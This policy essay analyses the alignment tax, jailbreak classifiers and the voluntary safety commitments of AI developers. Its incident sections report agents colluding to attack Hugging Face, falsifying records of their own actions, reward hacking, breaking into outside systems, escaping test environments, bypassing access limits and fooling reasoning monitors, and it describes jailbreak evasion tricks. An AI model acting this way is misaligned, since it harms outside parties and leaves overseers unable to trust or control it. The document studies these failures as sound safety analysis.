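Researchers measure the alignment tax against an unaligned version of the same system. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credits Paul Christiano with distinguishing two ways to deal with it. One is to get developers to bear the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, a theme of Christiano's 2020 talk, *Current work in AI alignment*. International regulation would take the first approach by making every developer bear the tax, while alignment research tries to reduce it.

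Leike divides the tax into lost performance, development costs and delay before release. His performance tax covers several things that are worth measuring separately, which gives five costs in all:

- Computing: the extra operations a safeguard needs each time the model answers.
- Lost performance: poorer results on tasks the model is allowed to do.
- Refusals: legitimate requests that the safeguard blocks.
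- Development: the staff, data and computing needed to create the safeguard.
- Delay: the time between having a capable model and being ready to release it.

Lost performance can be expressed as the extra computing needed to make up for it. If an aligned model needs T per cent more computing to match the unaligned one, Leike calls this a T per cent tax. A model that always needs two attempts where one used to be enough has a tax of 100 per cent. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30 per cent. (Leike gives 40, which counts the first attempt as an extra one.) The tax can also be negative, as it was for most uses of InstructGPT.

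Whether a developer adopts a safeguard voluntarily depends on how the safeguard's cost compares with the developer's own benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $10 million a year, saves the developer $4 million in accidents and lost business, and saves everyone else $100 million. A developer that cares only about profit will not adopt it, although society would be much better off if it did. If researchers cut the cost to $3 million, the same developer will adopt it without any rule. Research can therefore replace rules without making safety free, but only if it cuts the cost below the developer's own benefit, which may be a small part of the total.

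Leike thinks even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch between models. He gives the example of DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with tighter restrictions than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. More people went on to use the competitors, but he notes that the products also differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not have been the reason.

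### A safeguard that became much cheaper

The best measurements of a falling cost come from Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give answers its developer has tried to block. A universal jailbreak works on most of the forbidden questions in a field, which makes it especially dangerous because a novice trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one AI model to check users' requests and another to score the main model's answer as it is written. The second can stop an answer partway through. To train these models, called classifiers, they wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content and had a language model generate training examples of each.

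Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype protected by classifiers, with prizes of up to $15,000. The attackers tried to make it answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a jailbreak that got it to answer all ten in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, which covered chemical weapons, blocked over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14 per cent for the model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of real users' requests and added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. The success against human attackers and the moderate increases in refusals and computing therefore come from different versions.

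Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found weaknesses in the older design. Some attackers scattered a forbidden question through harmless text, and others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent on its own. Such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74 per cent to 32 and 49 per cent.

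Cunningham and colleagues first built a classifier that reads the question and answer together. This was safer but needed 50 per cent more computing. They then saved computing by having a small classifier screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, a linear probe does the screening by applying a simple formula to numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computing and sends about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the larger classifier.

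| Design | Computing, compared with the older design | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 28% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The computing figures compare the classifier systems with one another and leave out the main model. If the older design added about as much computing as the 23.7 per cent that Sharma and colleagues measured, the newest adds a little under 1 per cent, far below Leike's 10 per cent. The newest design also refuses only one request in 2,000, and a company seems unlikely to lose many customers over it.

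The gain in security is less certain than the saving. The final version's jailbreak rate is based on one successful attack in about 198,000 attempts, and a single success is too few to show that this version is safer than the two designs before it. No attacker found a universal jailbreak for the final version in roughly 1,700 hours, but experts outside the prize scheme found some for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

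These classifiers were part of a broader set of safeguards against weapons misuse that Anthropic put in place in May 2025. When it published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had done this alone and "at reasonable costs", and that some other companies had since introduced similar classifiers. The case for developer practices therefore looks sound for this kind of safeguard. But the classifiers address only misuse by people and don't make the model itself more trustworthy.

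### Costs that rise with capability

Some alignment costs should matter less as models grow. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT cost between 5 and 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3, and most of that work would have been the same for a model ten times larger. The first round of alignment training for GPT-3 took about nine months, but with experience OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three. Leike expected these methods to stop working once models took on tasks too hard for people to judge, and developers would then need new ones.

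Protecting a model's weights also becomes harder as the model becomes more worth stealing. RAND, an American research institute, has defined a series of security levels for AI developers, the highest of which, SL5, is meant to stop the most important operations of the world's most capable state hackers. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic concludes that the strictest safeguards in its earlier policy might be impossible without collective action. Cheaper classifiers would not solve this problem, because a company can't buy a state's help.

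Other safeguards use up time and staff. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of these costs:

- In February 2026 the company threw away three days of training on one model after it began finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly.
- In April it stopped all changes to its main training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of them.
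- In the spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.
- After the summer's security incidents it suspended the riskier training environments for several weeks.

Anthropic did not quantify any of this. How much ground a developer loses by delaying also depends on how fast its rivals are improving. Amodei thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, so the same delay may now set a developer back further, even as classifiers get cheaper.

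OpenAI faced similar burdens. In September 2026 it rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given a model that rating, and *Path to Astra* explains that the rating required stronger safeguards. The company had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, which it described as a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Both companies accepted some delay without a law, which counts in favour of developer practices. But neither was stopping AI development altogether, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) points out.

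AI systems may eventually do much of the alignment research, and Leike thinks a high performance tax on these systems would matter less because they would not be competing for customers. If alignment research for a new model would otherwise cost 1 per cent as much as developing the model, a 1,000 per cent tax would raise that to only 11 per cent. A delay would still matter because, Leike writes, if alignment research fell behind capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause, "which would be a very difficult coordination problem".

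### Why a good method may not reach everyone

InstructGPT shows that companies will adopt alignment methods that please their customers. But alignment includes both doing what the user wants and refusing to help the user harm other people. Leike notes that customers' preference for InstructGPT does not account for content restrictions, which may make a product less useful to them. Customers, including criminals, will pay for a model that follows instructions, but the market gives a developer much less reason to protect people who are not its customers.

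A developer that does not care about those people may therefore refuse even a very cheap safeguard. Besides the cost of running classifiers, a developer has to build them, pay people to attack them and update them when new jailbreaks appear. A small company has fewer customers over whom to spread these costs. Published research helps but may be incomplete. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their system to keep it secure.

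Open-weight models are a harder problem, because their users can remove even a safeguard that costs nothing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) warns that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as those involved in its July incident. Open-weight models trail the leading ones by only months.

A method is also hard to spread if nobody can tell whether it works. Jailbreak defences are comparatively easy to test, since an attacker either gets a detailed answer or doesn't. It is much harder to test how a model will behave in a situation its developers never thought of. Anthropic often could not tell from its evaluations whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. By early 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low,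 but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic judged the risk of its deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Events in the following year don't refute this, since the report covered older models and no catastrophe occurred. But Anthropic's tests did not reveal in advance what some of its newer models would do.

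### How well developers could align their own models in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic employ large safety teams and have strong reasons to avoid public failures, so their security incidents in 2026 are a good test of what willing developers can achieve.

OpenAI let outside researchers investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack, including some that recognised it went beyond their assigned task. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR assessed, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though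 only on a small scale.

The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they say those agents were often unreliable. The exact figures may therefore be somewhat off, but OpenAI's own account matches theirs on the main points.

OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. Its agents also rarely gave up. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Training had rewarded some similar cheating earlier, which may have made the problem worse. In late May, one team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not realise how significant this was.

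Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A mistake in the set-up had left the models connected to the internet, although their instructions said they had no access. The company first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but in September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models' behavior was also to blame. The models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to cause harm to complete a task.

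The company then recreated one of the situations in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had behaved worst, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. This is real progress, but 30 per cent is still very high. The figures may not carry over to ordinary use, because before doing harm the newer models always stated, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

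Another experiment shows more directly that careful training makes a difference. Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model tried to escape its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, misbehaved less. Anthropic has also reported substantial progress on older tests in which models resorted to blackmail, though its later research found new kinds of misbehaviour, such as altering records and hiding changes to code.

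Smaller failures continued into the autumn. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes models getting around access restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins, but it still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

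The models in the most serious incidents were running with reduced safeguards to let testers measure their abilities, so these cases do not show that everyday products are as dangerous. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

The incidents weaken the claim that good methods will be enough once they exist. Isolating a test from the internet is a well-known precaution, and Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. If a rule had required independent checks on test environments, those checks might have caught the mistake. But nobody yet knows how to build fully aligned models, so a rule requiring developers to build them would have achieved nothing. This is a problem for both sides of the argument, because developers can't use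 a method that researchers haven't found, whether voluntarily or under a treaty.

Amodei believes that delaying critical AI capabilities by a year or two, and spending that time on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks developers would need to coordinate to do this without losing their commercial advantage. If he is right, alignment research cannot fully replace agreements between developers, because it partly depends on them.

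### Using safe systems to defend against unsafe ones

Well-aligned systems could reduce the danger from careless developers even if those developers did not change their practices. In the earlier example of four careful developers and a careless fifth, the overall yearly risk of a catastrophe was 23 per cent. If defensive AI prevented half of the catastrophes the fifth developer would otherwise cause, that risk would fall to about 14 per cent.

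The figure of one-half is an assumption, and nobody has measured how much protection such systems would give. Amodei suggests the benefit is likely but gives no estimate. AI already does some defensive work inside the laboratories. After its incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, more than any human team could have read. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

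But AI defenders can make the same mistakes as the systems they watch. Anthropic tested some new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation. Defence also works better against some dangers than others. Someone who finds a software flaw before an attacker does can repair it, but no AI system can recall a pathogen after its release.

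Defenders would probably also need systems about as capable as the attackers'. That gives careful developers a reason to stay near the front, and Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The strategy could therefore increase the danger it is meant to reduce, particularly if the leading developers' systems are less well aligned than they think.

### Less need for compulsion, the same need for assurance

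Cheaper safety measures reduce the need for rules. Governments have little reason to force companies to train models to follow instructions, since customers already demand it. If a weapons classifier adds about 1 per cent to the cost of running a model, many companies will use one to protect their reputations, and a law would be needed mainly for those that refuse. Such a law would also be easier to pass, because other companies would have to do little to comply. Rules remain more important for long delays, the highest levels of security and decisions about releasing weights.

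Cheaper safety also reduces what a company can gain by cutting corners while a rival is careful. This can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each company prefers to be careful if it expects the others to be. Technical progress can make this change without a treaty, but it doesn't show companies what their rivals are doing, and outsiders would struggle to find out. Anthropic itself did not discover until August that one of its models had broken into outside systems in January.

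Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that have reported most about their own failures, now both want more than better safety methods. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that the world would benefit from having a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. In November, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before taking AI past agreed thresholds. It argued that a laboratory holding back alone could lose ground to competitors.

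## Promises that hold regardless of rivals and promises that depend on them

Until a system makes every developer slow down together, a careful company can only make promises. These can be unilateral, or they can be competitor-contingent, meaning that they depend on how its rivals behave.

A promise is credible if people have good reason to expect the company to keep it even after it becomes expensive to keep. An open-ended promise to stop work is not very credible, because no outsider can enforce it and the company can rewrite it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, where the plan that was best to announce is no longer the best one when it is time to carry it out.

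Good motives can make a company's promise to stop development less reliable. A company that cares only about profit would break the promise for money. A company that sincerely believes it is more careful than its rivals can also conclude that breaking the promise would make the world safer, since stopping would leave less careful companies in the lead.

### The 2023 promise and its exception

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a frontier safety policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of dangerous capability and matched each with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, that under this policy Anthropic would pause a model's development and release if the model was about to reach a level before the matching safeguards were ready.

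Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly undefined. It already expected that some of the later safeguards would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. It hoped that by the time those safeguards were needed, governments would have seen the danger and would help.

The first policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor is scaling in ..." that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help to prevent it. Critics soon objected that a company could always find a rival it considered reckless. The second version, of October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would also press the US government to act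 in that case.

From that point, Anthropic's commitment to pause depended on what its competitors did, but few people read it that way. The exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

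Anthropic also changed other parts of the policy. In October 2024 it doubled the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left too little time for better testing. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before reaching that level. In May 2025, the month in which it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. Each change had a plausible reason, but Anthropic was deciding what its own promise required.

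### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it could hardly persuade others to act on results it was unsure of. Second, governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Third, the safeguards at the higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible without collective action. Anthropic considered defining those levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

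Williams and Freund mention that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work.

The main argument for the change is that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while rivals carried on without strong safeguards. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest revision, Anthropic warns that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet.

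The race models only partly support this argument. In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone still reduces the overall risk, though by much less than a common rule would. In the two-team race, a lone commitment makes things worse only against a rival that takes almost no precautions. Anthropic must therefore assume either that it faces such a rival or that its presence at the frontier does a lot of good that the models leave out. It may be right, but it is badly placed to judge its own value, and some people who worry about AI risk disagree. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared it "not a safe AI lab".

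The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| A model that could... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
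| replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply safeguards of that strength to more uses and propose policies to governments | Safeguards that hold even against well-funded teams |
| commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, and on how the company monitors it | A strong argument that the model will not do this |
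| automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Do ambitious security research, log all critical development work and test alignment systematically | A strong argument covering state-backed thieves, the company's own staff and the model itself |

Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its own recommendations in the first and third rows. It makes no such forecast for the other two rows, where the recommended security is roughly RAND's second-highest level. In the last row, the recommended controls must stop even the chief executive from misusing a model.

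Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards but gave up promises about future ones. Those were the promises that might have forced it to stop.

### What Anthropic promises if its rivals are careful

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy contains the commitments that depend on what its competitors do, which apply in three scenarios. Two of these scenarios can require a delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

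If Anthropic has built or is about to build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead, so the company does not promise to fall behind its competitors.

If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it must match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, as far as it can judge. It must delay until it does.

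**One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival's safeguard reduces risk significantly more than its own, and could adopt something equally good at a similar or lower cost, it promises a significant effort to catch up but not necessarily a delay. This makes the race to the top a rule, and like that idea, it doesn't cover safeguards that would cost Anthropic much more than they cost the rival.

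None of these scenarios requires a delay in a close race if at least one serious competitor is careless, or if Anthropic cannot tell how careful a competitor is. Advocates of common rules fear this situation most, and it seems more likely than either a clear lead or a field of uniformly careful companies. The requirement that every relevant competitor be careful is especially hard to meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five such competitors and that Anthropic has an 80 per cent chance of getting strong evidence about each. If these chances are independent, it has only about a one in three chance of getting strong evidence about all five.

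In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other situations too. In the current text it goes a little further, saying it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no scenario applies. This leaves Anthropic free to be cautious, but a rival deciding how fast to go cannot rely on it.

Anthropic must publish an analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of continuing if it goes ahead when it considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies its work partly by saying that it adds little to that risk. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about competitors is a major part of its justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, must approve the report.

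### The importance of the starting point

Williams and Freund point out that under its old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors were careless. Now it starts from a lower level and raises it if competitors are careful or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

The difference matters most when companies know little about one another. Two developers using the old wording would each keep their high standard, because neither would have grounds for lowering it, while two using the new wording would each stay at their lower standard, because neither would have the evidence that obliged it to do more. Under the new wording, they could wait for each other indefinitely, even if both would have preferred to be careful together. This is an assurance game, in which one developer has to go first, and Appendix A requires Anthropic to do so only if it is clearly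 ahead.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is closer to Anthropic's old approach. OpenAI starts from a full set of required safeguards and may adjust them if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 exception. But OpenAI could meet the last condition with safeguards only slightly stronger than those of a very careless rival, and it decides for itself whether it has met the others.

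The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless all the relevant developers use them. It warns that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind does not list conditions that it must meet before relying on this clause, so rivals cannot tell when it might do less or by how much.

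All three companies have made their most demanding safeguards depend in some way on what other developers do. This is good evidence that no developer wants to bear the burden of safety alone, and it comes from the companies that would have to bear it.

### A threshold that keeps moving

Anthropic's two promises to delay depend on whether a model can automate AI research, which is hard to establish even from inside the company. A model meets the threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, as long as automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

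Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years would bring an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so a developer that achieved this in one year would have doubled its rate.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although METR agreed that the models of that date posed a low risk of catastrophe. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR used the company's private figures to calculate that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. With Anthropic's example as the baseline, that would be an improvement of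 about 76 times in a year instead of 81. The two could not be reliably distinguished with any existing measurement, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

In a safety report published on 9 November 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The next day it told investors that it had now met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner explains that the two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. But they leave it unclear whether Anthropic now counts as having a highly capable model or as being about to have one. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

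Anthropic also replaced this threshold in February 2026, then revised the new version in April and again in July. The July revision clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has found this difficult to define. That is believable, but it means rivals cannot predict from the published text when Anthropic will consider itself bound.

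In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects laboratories to treat such thresholds loosely in both directions. If a model technically crosses one but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. If a model is obviously dangerous but stays below the threshold, he expects the company to act as though it had crossed. On this view, outsiders can learn something about a company's intentions from its commitments, but what the company does still depends on its own judgement.

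### The pause that no clause required

Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 is a useful test because Amodei announced it as voluntary, not as required by the policy. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called it proactive and said that no security incident had prompted it. OpenAI's September delay, by contrast, followed the discovery that an internal model had got around security measures to reach the internet.

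A month before Amodei's announcement, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's filing for its stock market listing that it would not slow frontier development on its own. He also noted that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to use its models to build better ones. The delay shows that Anthropic was willing to slow down a little without its rivals. According to Nolan, Anthropic could extend the delay if its safety work was not far enough along by January, and was moving more than 100 additional employees from the teams that build its models to that work.

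The company's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, which counts against the idea that investors will always punish a short pause. However, one morning's trading cannot show that restraint is good for business, particularly for a company listed for less than two weeks.

This delay had a known minimum length, and the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to build others is also fixed. Outsiders would need access to the company to confirm that it had kept either promise. The 2023 promise, by contrast, could have stopped the company for years. A rational developer can credibly promise to accept a limited burden, and Williams and Freund suggest several more such promises that Anthropic could have made in February. They include minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, and board approval before it releases a model above a certain level of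 capability.

### Whether a weaker promise is better than a broken one

One obvious objection to the 2026 rewrite is that a promise a company drops when it becomes inconvenient was never a promise. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause before it had to carry it out, and said openly that it wanted to change the policy before reaching the higher levels. This hardly answers the objection, because Anthropic still reconsidered when the burden came into view, which committing in advance is meant to rule out.

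Williams and Freund defend the decision by comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have encouraged it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and offered something in return. They prefer the last option, though they at first reacted rather negatively to the new policy.

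Williams and Freund's argument is persuasive about what Anthropic should have done in February 2026, given that it was not going to pause. But it also implies that the strongest voluntary commitment in the industry was not credible, which is a reason to doubt such commitments in general. A promise that won't be kept has little value, though it can still affect what people do if they believe it, and Williams and Freund accept that some of those people have lost trust in Anthropic. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return. And they argue that if Anthropic really thinks this is a collective action problem, it should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei's legislative proposals in November partly addressed that criticism.

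Anthropic offered more openness in place of the lost promise. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report describing its models' dangers and safeguards and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must admit when it considers a model's risk significant, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable and does not regard as hard commitments. The company publicly grades its own progress towards them.

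How much this is worth depends on who checks the reports. In February, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic judged how well its models could do AI research mainly from a survey of 16 of its own staff, because most of its tests had become too easy for the models. By the autumn, METR had access to the private version of the August report and much other unpublished information. Drawing on these, it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, and Zinner adds that METR thought the public version understated how much progress had accelerated. Someone reading only the published report could not have found this out.

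The policy requires such a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at any time. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the trust's approval, and may not pick anyone with a financial interest in the company. The reviewers can criticise a decision but cannot stop it. Williams and Freund doubt that admitting to unacceptable risk in a report would cause as much alarm as actually pausing, and a company could publish such a report and carry on.

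The competitor-contingent commitments are also hard to apply in practice. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether a scenario applies. It hopes that companies will make their safety work easy for others to check. Outside reviews like METR's could help if every major developer accepted them and the reviewers could share their main findings with competitors. This would be more useful than any rewording of the appendix. But companies have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. Anthropic, for example, withheld some of its forecasts because they might help other developers move faster.

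### What competition law allows rivals to promise each other

Developers could try to solve these problems by agreeing to slow down together, but in the United States they would have to consider the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Two companies that agree to postpone their next models are agreeing to limit what they sell, as cartels do. A company that slows down alone does not have this problem, because it has made no agreement with a competitor.

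Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court replied that Congress had already chosen competition and that a private group could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Regulators also have reason to be suspicious of joint safety projects. In 1969 American car makers settled a lawsuit in which the government accused them of using an agreement on pollution control to delay cleaner equipment.

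Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver of these laws so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

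The subscribers will have to prove that there was an agreement. Companies do not break this part of the law by reaching the same conclusion separately or by taking account of what their rivals do in public. Appendix A looks fairly safe because Anthropic wrote it alone and can follow it without speaking to a competitor. The legal risk would grow if companies negotiated matching clauses or privately told one another their release dates, but such contact would also make a promise that depends on rivals much easier to rely on. Companies can exchange safety methods with less risk, because sharing a better safeguard does not in itself limit what anyone sells.

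Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which discussions they would not challenge, which might be enough for talks about testing methods or security. Guidance would give less protection to an agreement on pacing, because it does not bind the courts or private plaintiffs such as the subscribers who sued in September. Congress could block such lawsuits by passing an exemption, but a broad one might also protect companies that used safety as a pretext for keeping prices high or shutting out newcomers.

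A law that made every developer wait would avoid the difficulty, because companies that obey the same law do not need an agreement with one another. The waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose would do this for American companies. It would not bind Chinese developers, so an American company that feared Chinese competition would still have the same reason to hurry.

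## Whether companies keep voluntary commitments and whether rivals copy them

No law yet makes every developer wait, so for now the public depends largely on what companies have promised. People who favor relying on developers' own practices consider this tolerable because they expect good practice to spread. For that to work, companies have to keep their promises, rivals have to copy the practices that matter, and the developers most likely to cause harm have to take part. The evidence is fairly encouraging on whether the largest American companies keep their promises, mixed on whether rivals copy them, and discouraging on who takes part.

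### The 2023 promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included having people attack the companies' models before release, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and rewarding outsiders who reported flaws.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had done by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on about three quarters, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

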